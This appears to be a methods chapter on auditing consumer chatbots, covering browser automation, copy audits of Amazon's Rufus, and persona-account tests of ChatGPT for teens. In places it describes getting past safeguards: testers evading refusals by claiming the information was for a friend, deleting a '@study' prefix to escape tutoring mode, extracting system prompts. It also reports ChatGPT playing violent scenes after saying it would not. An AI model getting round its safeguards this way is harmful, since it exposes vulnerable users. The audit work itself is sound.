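To test a chatbot by hand, a tester needs an account, a list of questions and somewhere to store the answers. For each question, the tester opens a new conversation, pastes the question, copies the answer, and notes the date and the model named on the screen. Pu and colleagues collected 300 ChatGPT answers this way in April 2026 and 126 usable answers from ChatGPT Health in August. They note that this method mirrors what consumers do but is hard to scale, especially when companies update their models so often.

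A person at the screen can notice things that nobody thought to program for, such as a health mode that fails to switch on. But the way that person copies answers can change the results. In the study by Pu and colleagues, ChatGPT's copy button left out the GPT-5.4 preamble. ChatGPT's answers averaged 451 words with the preamble and 380 without it, compared with 425 for the API. Both differences from the API were statistically significant, so a tester who relied on the copy button would have reported that ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the API's, when they were actually longer.

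The main drawback of entering questions by hand is the time it takes. If each answer takes two minutes, 426 answers take about 14 hours, which one person can manage. The 7,290 prompts that Wang and colleagues planned for each chatbot option would take 243 hours, or about six working weeks, and they tested seven options. Tired testers also skip questions, paste into an old conversation or forget to change the model. A screenshot or saved page for every answer lets a second person check for these mistakes.

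Typing by hand still makes sense for small studies, and for red-teaming, where each message depends on the previous answer. A tester who only wants to show that a failure can happen may need just one well-recorded conversation.

### Software that operates a browser

In browser automation, a program opens an ordinary browser, types into the message box, presses the send button and reads the page, as a person would. Web developers use the same technique to test their own sites. Under Sandvig and colleagues' classification, browser automation is a sock puppet audit when the software poses as a user through accounts made for the purpose.

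Wang and colleagues ran Google Chrome in visible windows on a Mac and controlled it through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets other programs give the browser commands. They wrote six collectors, each for one company's site, and have published the code.

1. Create the accounts. The researchers opened five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, three Claude Pro accounts and three Google AI Pro accounts, with the same visible settings within each company. They switched off chat history, memory and other personalisation. They also rotated the five runs of each test among the accounts, so that one oddly treated account could not determine a result.
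2. Give each session a fresh browser profile, with no cookies or stored site data. An operator then logged in by hand, and the software checked that the message box was available.
3. Choose the model. The software selected it again before every prompt, which protects against a site that quietly returns to its default.
4. Open a new conversation, so that earlier questions cannot influence the answer. The researchers also deleted stored conversations at the start of each run.
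5. Submit the prompt. The software typed it into the box, because one site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. It held each session at this point until the others were ready, then released the prompts to the API and the chat window within seconds of each other.
6. Detect that the answer is complete. Chatbots display text as they generate it, and a pause can look like the end. The software checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the site had finished.
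7. Extract the answer. The software first saved the entire page. A second program later found the final answer in it, converted it to plain text and removed buttons, model labels, citation markers and duplicated text.
8. Log everything. The researchers filed each saved page by model, benchmark, question and run, and never overwrote one. Separate logs recorded timeouts, retries and login failures.
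9. Rerun the failures. If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, the software refreshed the page once. If an answer was still unfinished after ten minutes, it opened a new conversation and sent the prompt again.

The researchers describe the second step in two ways. They write in the main text that every query got a fresh browser instance, but the appendix has each profile lasting for a whole run, so that the account stayed logged in. The appendix's account is more plausible, because otherwise somebody would have had to log in by hand thousands of times.

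Saving the page before extracting the answer is probably the most useful habit to copy. If the extraction program has a mistake, the researchers can fix it and rerun it on the saved pages. Otherwise they would have to ask the chatbot the questions again, and the company might have changed it by then.

In the ninth step, testers need a rule for handling refusals. Wang and colleagues recorded each refusal as a response and did not resend the prompt. Resending it until the chatbot complied would overstate how often the product complies.

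The procedure lost very few answers. The released dataset has 102,048 of the 102,060 expected from seven systems, two routes, five runs and 1,458 items. The paper does not report how many prompts were resent, though. That could matter for reasoning models, since an answer may take more than ten minutes because the question is hard for the model, and resending the prompt gives it another try.

The simultaneous release in step five protects the comparison between an API and its product, but not comparisons between companies. The researchers put the ARC science questions to ChatGPT on 6 and 7 March and to Claude between 12 and 15 March. They collected the HellaSwag answers of three systems on 24 May, more than two months after those of the other four, apparently because they had to replace runs sent without an instruction to answer with a single letter.

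### SycoUI

Klem and Peters built a similar pipeline, SycoUI, for their study of sycophancy. It is written in Python with Patchright, a browser-automation library, and the code is public. Each chatbot site has its own adapter, a piece of code that navigates the site, selects the model, submits the question, detects when the answer is complete and extracts it. When a company redesigns its page, the tester has to repair only that site's adapter.

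SycoUI saves each answer as soon as it is complete, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped. SycoUI also identified failed or incomplete answers and reran them where possible. Across the API and the chat window, the researchers excluded 16 of 19,000 pairs of moral verdicts.

| | Wang and colleagues | Klem and Peters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies tested | 3 | 4 |
| Chat-window answers | About 51,000 | 36,000 |
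| Runs of each prompt in the chat window | 5 | 3 |
| Runs of each prompt through the API | 5 | 1 per temperature setting |
| Timing of the two routes | Within seconds | No synchronisation described |
| Accounts | 11, with plans named | Not described |
| Stated limit on speed | 150 prompts per three hours | None |

The biggest weakness of the SycoUI study is that Klem and Peters give dates for their chat-window answers but not for their API answers. None of the four model names they used in the API includes a date, and the name for GPT-5.3 ends in "latest", so a model update between the two collections could have contributed to the differences they found.

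The researchers also say little about the accounts they used. A new conversation leaves out earlier messages, but the model can still receive memories stored in the account. The paper does not mention whether the researchers switched memory off. Before starting, anyone who reuses SycoUI should decide whether to turn memory off and record the subscription plan.

SycoUI's strength is its large samples. In the moral sycophancy test, it put 2,000 posts about quarrels to each chatbot, three times each, while Wang and colleagues used 200 posts, five times each. A tester who is interested in one behaviour and has a limited number of messages will often do better with more prompts and fewer repetitions.

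### How long does it take?

Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 prompts in any three-hour window, which allows up to 1,200 a day, and paused for two hours whenever a site displayed a notice that they had reached a limit. They did this to respect the companies' limits, avoid burdening live services and set off fewer bot-detection systems.

The table shows how long several jobs would take at that speed in one stream, with prompts sent one at a time.

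| Job | Prompts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One system, 1,458 items, five runs | 7,290 | 6.1 |
| All seven systems, 1,458 items, five runs | 51,030 | 42.5 |
| One system, undistilled six-benchmark suite, one run | 28,659 | 23.9 |
| One system, undistilled six-benchmark suite, five runs | 143,295 | 119.4 |
| One chatbot in the SycoUI study | 9,000 | 7.5 |

These are minimum times. Testers could have sent 100 prompts during each two-hour pause. The cap also works out to one prompt every 72 seconds, so testing will go more slowly than the cap allows if the model reasons for several minutes per prompt.

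Running streams in parallel shortens the calendar time. The paper does not state whether the cap applied to each account, session or company, but the schedule shows that it was not company-wide. The researchers put 237 maths problems to three Claude models five times each on 13 and 14 March, a total of 3,555 prompts, and a company-wide cap would have allowed only 2,400 in those two days. A tester who copies the figure of 150 should therefore not assume that the total load on each company was that low.

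Judging by their dates, Klem and Peters collected about 600 answers per chatbot per day, half of what the cap would allow, and about 500 a day for ChatGPT's moral verdicts.

A fast typist might manage 30 prompts an hour, so capped software is not dramatically faster in a single window. But software can run overnight and in several windows at once, and it records every answer the same way. Running around the clock does not seem to distort the results. Wang and colleagues found that the hour and the day of the week explained only about 0.1% or less of the variation in whether an answer was correct.

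### Smaller benchmarks

The full suite is impractical because it would take 119 days per system, and a company would probably have updated the product long before the end. Wang and colleagues instead used 858 questions from Metabench, a selection by Kipnis and colleagues that keeps about 3% of the original. A distilled benchmark like this keeps the questions that reveal the most about a model's ability. For example, if every model answers the same hundred questions correctly, the designers can drop most of them because they don't help show which model is better.

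Shortened benchmarks give less detailed results. Metabench has only 96 questions for MMLU's 57 subjects, fewer than two for each, so a tester cannot tell whether a chatbot is weak in, say, law. Each question is also worth about one percentage point in a single run, so a gap of that size between two scores may come down to one answer.

Rare failures are easier to miss with a smaller run. If a product garbles one answer in 1,000 at random, a run of 858 questions has about a 58% chance of including at least one garbled answer, while the full suite would contain about 29.

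A distilled set can also be wrong for the tester's purpose. Its compilers chose questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and these may not be the questions that a product's instructions or filters affect most. A tester looking for those effects may do better with prompts written to detect them. For the three benchmarks on user risks, Wang and colleagues instead drew items at random, including 200 of BBQ's 58,492.

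Wang and colleagues claim only to compare two routes using the same questions on both, and none of this undermines that comparison. They do not try to recover the score a system would get on the full benchmark, so their scores are not comparable with published full-benchmark results.

### Where browser collection breaks

Browser software finds the message box and the answer by their position or label in the page's code. A company can change that code at any time without notice. If the software then stops with an error, the tester loses some time. It is worse if the software keeps running and saves the wrong text, such as a menu label or the previous answer. Testers can catch this by comparing a few saved pages with the extracted text every day.

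Stray text from the page can also create a false difference between the API and the product. The original scoring program for the "Am I the Asshole" test looked for a verdict in the first five characters of an answer. Some text extracted from Claude's page began with "Claude responded:", which would have pushed the verdict past those five characters, but only in the chat-window answers. Wang and colleagues removed the label and widened the search to 150 characters. They then checked 1,280 items that the software had marked wrong or unreadable and found that it had misread 17, ten of them from TruthfulQA.

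Cleaning can also remove data that matters. Stripping out citation markers is harmless when the answer is a single letter, but it would ruin a study of which websites a chatbot recommends. Pu and colleagues stored the cited links separately before they measured the prose. If links appear only after a click or hover, a saved page may not contain them, so the software has to reveal them before saving.

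Some product features, such as Gemini's web search, cannot be turned off. Wang and colleagues began each prompt with a request not to search, and they added the same request to the API prompts to keep the two inputs identical. They do not report how often Gemini searched anyway. Testers who rely on such a request should check the saved pages for citations or search notices and report how many answers contain them.

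Rate limits, which restrict how many messages an account may send in a given period, are easier to plan for than bot detection. Companies try to identify automated visitors to prevent spam, fraud and the copying of their models. A site may interrupt the session with a test to check that the visitor is human, log the account out or suspend it. When a site blocked Wang and colleagues' software, the session ended. Klem and Peters list bot detection among the hazards of collecting answers this way. A blocked tester can slow down, go back to typing by hand or ask the company for permission. The tester should report the gap in the data. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automation.

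A company that suspects automation could block the session openly, which leaves a record, or respond silently, for instance by routing the session to a cheaper model. There is no evidence of silent responses in either study, but Wang and colleagues' check for differences between accounts could not have revealed them, because software controlled all of those accounts. Testers could check for them by typing a sample of the same prompts by hand, from an ordinary account during the same days. Neither paper reports doing this.

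### Reading or repeating the page's requests

When a user presses send, the chat page sends the message to the company's server in a web request and displays the reply. A chatbot without a public API therefore usually has a private one, which the company built for its own page and can change without notice.

Testers can read this traffic without interfering with it. Ordinary browsers include developer tools that list a page's requests and the server's replies, and a tester can save that list along with the answer. The list may contain the raw text before the page formats it, the exact timing and the full addresses of cited sources. Sometimes it also includes details the page doesn't display, such as search queries or an internal name for the model. If that name changes partway through a study, the model may have changed too, but the name doesn't prove which checkpoint produced an answer,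 since companies can reuse names.

Reading the network traffic adds little work to a study that already uses a browser, and it provides a backup if extracting the replies from the page fails. But the tester has to learn an undocumented format and notice when it changes. Saved traffic can also contain login credentials and personal data, which the tester must remove before sharing the files.

Other testers write a program that sends the server the same kind of request the page sends, without opening the page. This is faster because nothing has to load or scroll, but the results are weaker evidence about the product. The page may add information to a message, hide part of a reply or display a warning next to it, and the program misses all of this. The program may also send a combination of settings that no real user could choose.

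Direct requests also fail more often. Servers commonly require short-lived codes supplied by the company's own page, and may reject requests without them as attacks. A tester blocked this way has the same options as one blocked by bot detection. Wang and colleagues, like Klem and Peters, went through the visible page, which was slower but kept their tests closer to what users see.

### Phone apps and messaging services

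Those two studies and the one by Pu and colleagues all used chatbots on the web, so their results don't show how the matching phone apps behave. An app may run an older version of the product, have access to the phone's location, or receive instructions to keep answers short for a small screen.

A tester can operate an app by hand while the phone records its screen. To send many questions, testers can use app-testing software that finds the text box, types each question and presses the buttons, either on a real phone or on an *emulator*, a phone simulated on a computer. Testers should also record the app's version number, the phone's operating system and its language and location settings. Long answers run over several screens, so a single screenshot rarely captures them in full.

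Testing through a mobile app costs more than testing through a browser because the tester may need several phones and phone numbers. An app may not run on an emulator, or may force an update in the middle of a study. Its traffic is also harder to read than a web page's, since many apps reject connections that pass through a recording tool.

On a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram, the chatbot appears as a contact, and the tester writes to it from an account tied to a phone number. The app saves the conversation with a time on every message, which makes it easy to keep a record. Keeping questions separate is much harder, because there may be no button for a new conversation, and each question then follows all the earlier ones in the same chat. The tester can look for a reset command or use a fresh account. If neither is possible, the tester should vary the order of the questions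 between runs to see whether earlier ones affect the answers.

Testers also struggle to tell when an answer is complete. A chatbot may send one answer as four short messages, with pauses between them and no sign that the fourth is the last. Testers need a fixed rule, such as treating an answer as complete after 60 seconds of silence, but this wait slows down every question. Messaging services also restrict accounts that send many similar messages, because spammers do the same.

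### Voice lines

To test a voice line, the tester calls the number, speaks or plays a recording, and records the reply. Prepared recordings are better for repeated tests because each call gets the same input. Testers can also make versions that differ in only one way, such as the accent or the background noise. Live callers are better at handling an unexpected question from the system, because a recording will keep playing over it.

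Testers can't speed up phone calls. With 200 questions, three calls for each and three minutes per call, one line would be busy for 30 hours, not counting the time needed to listen to the results. Menus, hold music and requests for a customer number add to this, and some calls may be passed to a human employee, whose time the test then uses up.

In a voice call, the product may mishear the caller, and the tester's transcription software may mishear the product. If a caller asks about a payment of fifteen pounds and the transcript of the reply contains "fifty", either error could be responsible. The results should include the product's errors, because the public experiences them too, but not the tester's transcription errors. Only the original audio can show which kind of error occurred, so the tester should keep it where the law allows recording. A person should listen to every call that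 looks like a failure in the transcript, and to a sample of those that look correct.

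## Can a copy stand in for the real chatbot?

Testers who can't type enough prompts by hand, or keep browser software running, sometimes build an imitation of the chatbot and test that instead. They take the language model that the product probably runs on, give it the product's likely system prompt, and send their questions through the model's API. This method, called a *copy audit*, is much faster than testing the product, but the tester has to show separately that the results also hold for the product.

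### Four questions to ask first

Harvey and colleagues suggest that a tester answer four questions before building a copy:

- **Resources:** Can the tester afford to test the real chatbot? If so, a copy is probably unnecessary.
- **Base model:** Does the tester know which model the chatbot uses, and is that model available through an API? If not, the copy probably won't behave much like the product, and testing it may tell the tester little.
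- **System prompt:** Does the tester know the hidden instructions? If not, the same warning applies.
- **Guardrails:** Does the chatbot rely on safeguards outside the model, and can the tester reproduce them? If not, the copy may still be useful, but the tester shouldn't judge it on anything those safeguards are meant to affect.

They worked through the questions for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, and later built a copy of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The two cases look quite different.

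| | Khanmigo | Rufus |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the real product | Needs a paid subscription and typing by hand | Free to Amazon's US customers, but needs typing by hand |
| Base model | GPT-4 Turbo, with a planned move to GPT-4o | Amazon's own, with no public API |
| System prompt | The chatbot revealed a realistic-looking one when asked, in October 2024 | An unverified text on GitHub |
| Parts missing from a copy | A calculator for numerical problems | Amazon's catalogue, reviews and order pages |

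A copy of Khanmigo would have no calculator, so a tester would have to ignore its arithmetic mistakes. The tester would know to do this only because Khan Academy announced the calculator. If a company adds a filter without telling anyone, an outsider can't know which of the copy's results to ignore.

The fourth question covers only guardrails, but a copy may also lack the documents and tools that the product uses to find its answers. For Rufus, this gap mattered more than the guardrails did.

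### The Rufus audit

Harvey and colleagues ran a five-step audit to find out whether Rufus serves people equally well when they write in different forms of English.

1. **Choose the target and the way in.** They used the Amazon phone app and typed every prompt by hand. This tested the whole product, including its access to the catalogue, and let them start a chat on a particular product's page.
2. **Collect realistic prompts.** They took 30 questions from two Amazon announcements, one suggesting what customers might ask Rufus and one listing what customers had been asking. Some were general, such as what to consider when buying headphones. Others concerned a particular product, such as whether a jacket was machine washable, or a past order. For questions about a product, they picked one at random from the first page of search results.
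3. **Vary the prompts.** They kept the standard American English version of each question and made five others, in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less tidy in three stages, by removing the capital letters, then the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. Thirty questions in six forms of English and four degrees of tidiness make 720 prompts.
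4. **Collect and grade the answers.** They opened a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after every question. Rufus consistently gave the same answer when they repeated a prompt, so they sent each one only once. They graded every answer for unsureness and incorrectness.
5. **Compare the grades** between the forms of English, and between combinations of dialect and tidiness.

An answer was *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information. It was *incorrect* if it contained a factual mistake. When one prompt misspelled OLED, for example, Rufus replied that "Olde TVs" were known for their vintage look. A correct answer to a question about a specific product had to point to relevant text on the product page, and a correct answer to a question about an order had to link to the customer's order page.

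The researchers translated the questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to standard American English. *Multi-VALUE*, by Ziems, Held and colleagues, describes a system that covers 50 English dialects and 189 linguistic features. It applies many of its rules at random, at rates based on how common each feature is. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, so the 720 prompts were not all distinct, although the researchers' paper calls them distinct. Some Appalachian prompts initially changed so much that the researchers thought the meaning had shifted, so they generated those again.

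Rufus was unsure significantly more often with prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than with prompts in standard American English. It was incorrect significantly more often with prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers report that typing errors made the differences larger. Among prompts with typing errors, however, the difference in incorrect answers was significant only for Singaporean English. Each dialect had just 30 such prompts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference for the other dialects.

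### Questions without "is"

Most of the trouble with product questions came from *zero copula*, the omission of the verb "to be", which occurs often in African American and Singaporean English. A speaker may ask "This jacket machine washable?" where standard American English has "Is this jacket machine washable?" Rufus answered questions about a specific product incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%) when they included the verb and in 25 of 36 cases (69%) when they omitted it. In those 25 cases, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering, so a customer who asked whether a jacket was machine washable would get links to different jackets.

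A likely explanation is that, without its verb, the question looks like a shopper's search query. The audit couldn't confirm this because only Amazon can see what makes Rufus run a search.

The difference is much too large to dismiss, but the evidence is narrow. All 144 prompts are versions of just six questions about specific products, each written in six forms of English and at four degrees of tidiness. Since the researchers made the untidy versions from the tidy ones, the 36 prompts without the verb are probably nine sentences in four versions each. Harvey and colleagues also describe the prompts with and without the verb as otherwise identical, but one of their examples, "this here jacket machine washable?", adds "here" as well as omitting "is". A follow-up test could take a few hundred product questions and remove only the verb.

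Even so, the finding is useful to a company because it identifies a specific pattern that engineers can reproduce and fix. The researchers suggest that training Rufus to handle such patterns could greatly improve its service to people who write this way.

### The copy of Rufus

Rufus was a poor candidate for a copy by the researchers' own criteria, since they knew neither its model nor its system prompt. They built one anyway to show what the method involves. They based it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Searching the web, they found a GitHub page with a prompt that somebody claimed to have extracted from Rufus, but they could not verify the claim. They set the temperature to zero and started a new conversation for every question.

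The researchers gave the copy 1,620 prompts, including those from the manual audit. Because Multi-VALUE applies its rules partly at random, they could translate the same 30 questions again and get slightly different wording. This gave them more examples of each dialect but no new topics.

Because the copy had no access to Amazon's product information, the researchers could not grade its answers for correctness and graded only whether it was unsure. Like Rufus, the copy was unsure more often when prompts were in the less favoured dialects, and most often when these prompts also contained typing errors. On prompts given to both, the grades for the copy and Rufus matched more than 90% of the time. Harvey and colleagues conclude that copy audits can be useful, but testers must check carefully how closely the copy matches the product.

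Testing the copy could not have revealed the problem with the missing verb. That failure happened when Rufus searched the catalogue instead of reading the product page, and the copy had no catalogue or product page. A tester with only the copy would have concluded that Rufus asks some customers for clarification too often, and would have missed the more serious fault.

### How good is 90% agreement?

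Even two unrelated systems can agree on more than 90% of prompts if both are seldom unsure. Suppose each is unsure on a random 5% of prompts, independently of the other. Both are then unsure on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of prompts and both are confident on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

Researchers often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

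kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the kappa for an observed agreement of exactly 90% at several rates of unsureness, assuming the product and the copy are unsure equally often.

| Each is unsure on | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 90% observed | Product's unsure answers that the copy matches |
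|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of prompts | 90.5% | −0.05 | None |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.76 | 83% |

The same 90% could come from a useless copy or a fairly good one. The copy matches none of the product's unsure answers in the top row and five out of six in the bottom row.

Harvey and colleagues chart how often Rufus and the copy were unsure but don't give the numbers, and they say only that agreement was above 90%. The copy's chart also covers all 1,620 prompts, including many that Rufus never received. Their report therefore doesn't establish how much better than chance the agreement was. A table of four counts would have been enough: both unsure, only Rufus unsure, only the copy unsure, and neither unsure.

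Dialect and typing errors made both systems less sure, which is some evidence that their agreement wasn't pure chance. But many language models might struggle with the same misspelled sentences, whether or not they resemble Rufus. To check this, a tester could send the prompts to GPT-4o-mini without the Rufus instructions, and to another company's model. If these matched Rufus just as well, the agreement would reflect how language models handle unusual text and would be little evidence of the copy's quality.

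### Does a better-informed copy do better?

Rufus was a hard case because so much about it was secret. Wang and colleagues had closely matching API models for the consumer chatbots they studied, and they tested whether adding the circulated system prompts would eliminate the differences between the API and the chat window. They found prompts for five of their seven systems, giving 45 system-benchmark pairs.

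The prompts did make the API less consistent, bringing it close to the chat windows. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the chat windows, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is a weaker match than the figures suggest, because two systems can change their answers equally often but on entirely different questions.

For accuracy, Wang and colleagues report that the average gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. These figures don't match their results table, where the absolute gaps for the 45 pairings average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could arise if the researchers averaged the differences between single runs. Their conclusion holds with either set of figures, since the prompts did not shrink the typical gap.

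The copies look nearly perfect if gains and losses are allowed to cancel, because they scored higher than the chat windows in some tests and lower in others. On average, the chat windows scored 3.4 points below the plain API but only 0.5 points below the API with the prompts. Across individual pairings, the prompts brought the API closer to the chat window in 28 and moved it further away in 17.

The test based on Reddit quarrels shows this most clearly. The table gives the percentage of quarrels in which each system avoided siding with both parties.

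| System | Plain API | API with circulated prompt | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The copy of GPT-5.4 Thinking scored within about two points of the product. For Claude Opus, the prompt moved the copy's score away from the product's, and for Gemini it moved the score toward the product's but overshot. A tester couldn't have known which of these had happened without the chat-window results.

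The copy matched ChatGPT least closely for GPT-5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. The model scored 91.3% in ChatGPT and 88.3% through the plain API, but only 63.0% when the circulated prompt of supposed instructions was added. The prompt therefore widened the gap from three points to 28. The average absolute gap rose only because of this pairing. Without it, the average would have fallen slightly, from 3.9 to 3.6 points.

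Wang and colleagues also varied settings that an API exposes, changing the temperature, *top-p* (which restricts the model to its most probable next words), and the amount of reasoning one at a time. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons involving temperature and top-p. It changed significantly in only one of the eight involving reasoning, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where the range was 2.2 points.

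These results make it less likely that different settings explain the gap, but they don't rule it out. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and a 4.2-point range for Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant. They also tested the settings only on HellaSwag and BBQ (the stereotype benchmark), where the average gaps were small, and not on the Reddit quarrels, where the gap was largest. They did not combine the settings with the circulated prompts.

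The experiment can't show whether a perfect copy is possible, because the researchers couldn't verify the circulated prompts or the products' checkpoints. But outsiders who build copies usually face the same uncertainties, so they can reasonably expect similar results.

### Where a copy helps

A copy can help investigate which part of a chatbot might cause a fault. Harvey and colleagues suggest changing one component at a time and rerunning the audit, which outsiders can't do with the product itself. If a copy of a tutoring chatbot gives away answers only when a particular instruction is present, that instruction is a likely cause. This doesn't prove that it causes the fault in the real tutor, where a filter or another instruction might cancel its effect. The method works better for the company's own staff, who have the actual prompt and know which model they use.

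Copies can also help testers decide which prompts to type into the product. But testers who try only the prompts that made the copy fail will miss failures the copy doesn't share, as with the missing verb. They should add a random sample of the prompts the copy handled well.

Suppose a copy fails on 300 of 5,000 prompts. The tester types those 300 into the product, which fails on 120 of them. The tester also types in 300 of the other 4,700, chosen at random, and the product fails on six. That is 2%, which suggests about 94 failures among the 4,700. The estimated total is 214 failures, or 4.3% of all the prompts, and the copy would have missed about 44% of those failures. The tester gets a usable estimate for the product by typing 600 prompts instead of 5,000, although the 94 is uncertain because it rests on only six failures.

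A tester should not publish a product's failure rate, or claim that the product is safe, based on tests of a copy. The copy may lack a filter that would have stopped a bad answer, or a search tool that would have caused one. It also goes out of date when the company changes the product, and the tester may not notice.

Harvey and colleagues recommend at least a small manual audit to compare a copy with the real chatbot. If failures are rare, a small random sample won't contain enough of them to judge the copy by. At a failure rate of 5%, 100 prompts would produce about five failures. If the copy reproduced four of those, the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures it reproduces would run from about 28% to 99%. It is better to include many prompts on which the real chatbot is already known to fail, along with some that it handles well, and to report the results for the two groups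 separately.

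## How do testers stand in for real users?

Researchers who compare a chat window with an API try to keep the test account free of history and personal details. Ordinary users vary in age, have account histories, and can chat for hours at a time. Some safeguards apply only to certain users, so a tester with a blank adult account will never trigger them.

Testers can get closer to ordinary use in three ways. They can open an account for an invented user, have a language model write the user's side of a long conversation, or work with real users. Real users can help by asking the tester's questions from their own accounts or by handing over old conversations.

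| Method | What is real | What the tester invents | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona account | The product, with its settings for that kind of user | The person, the history and the messages | Age settings, parental controls, dangerous subjects |
| Language model as user | The product, or only its model if the test runs through an API | The person and the instructions for playing them | Many long conversations |
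| Lent account | The account, with its memory and settings | The questions | Effects of personalisation |
| Donated conversations | The person, the account and the messages | Nothing | Finding out what people ask and what answers they got |

### Invented teenagers

A *persona account* is an account that a tester sets up to look like a particular kind of user, such as a 14-year-old. The tester registers with the persona's age and writes in character. For dangerous subjects there is often no acceptable alternative, since nobody should ask a real child to send a chatbot messages about suicide.

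Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, relies heavily on test accounts. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes teen personas that range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, its testers register accounts as children or teenagers and leave the product's protections for that age switched on.

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT called *Fake Friend* (2025). The testers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, whom CCDH describes in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The testers sent 20 prompts as each teenager, in conversations of up to two hours. They easily got round refusals by claiming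 that they wanted the information for a friend or a presentation, according to *Fake friend*, a summary on the website Commbox.

CCDH's best-known number came from the API, not from these accounts. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. An Associated Press story carried by Global News (2025) described them as ChatGPT's responses. But an API request doesn't go through a ChatGPT account, so it has no birth date or parental controls. When Kirgis and colleagues compared the two routes that autumn, GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a 13-year-old's account would have received harmful responses.

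The persona conversations are better evidence about the product, although they show only that the failures could happen. They also suggest that the missing birth date may have mattered little at the time. In PBS's copy of the Associated Press story, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the reporters noted that ChatGPT seemed to ignore a fake account's age. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later, so a tester today would face a different product.

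### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and screen features that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished a round of tests on teen accounts. It repeated them after the launch and published the results on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

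The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. They linked some accounts to a parent's account and mostly kept the default settings, with memory on. OpenAI never asked them to prove their age.

ChatGPT refused all explicit sexual role-play before and after the launch. It was less strict about violence, and sometimes played a scene after saying it would not.

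Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The app does this by putting "@study" in front of each message, which a teenager can easily delete. When the testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. This finding barely depends on the persona the testers used, because anyone who deletes the prefix leaves the tutoring mode.

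The largest part of the test concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts that contained each kind of help. All the answers went to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

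| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68 | 58 |
| A general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| Any of these three | 77 | 74 |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered none of the three resources for 26% of the 201 prompts. The institute based its statement that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals on this figure. But ChatGPT had already missed 23% before the launch, a difference of about six answers.

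The decline in hotlines is clearer, but the change varied widely by subject. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its answers to depression prompts before the launch and only 3% after. The figure fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the clinical experts thought none was necessary.

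It is hard to say whether the new teen mode caused any of these changes because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two explanations. If adults had also stopped seeing hotline numbers, a model update would be the likelier cause. The institute also did not calculate how often its graders agreed, though they had little room to disagree about whether an answer names a hotline.

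The institute expects a product to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT failed to meet that standard in both rounds, regardless of what caused the changes.

### Four alerts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI finds signs of serious danger in the teenager's conversations. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before sending the first message.

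The testers played four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, was suicidal; Priya, 13, harmed herself; and Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, had eating disorders. Each had a backstory, a set of opening messages and instructions for how the disclosures should deepen. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

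The wider mental-health testing produced only four alerts. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, and the parent account received two alerts. One came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from a different account and got two more, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Three of the four alerts were about suicide or self-harm and one was about disordered eating.

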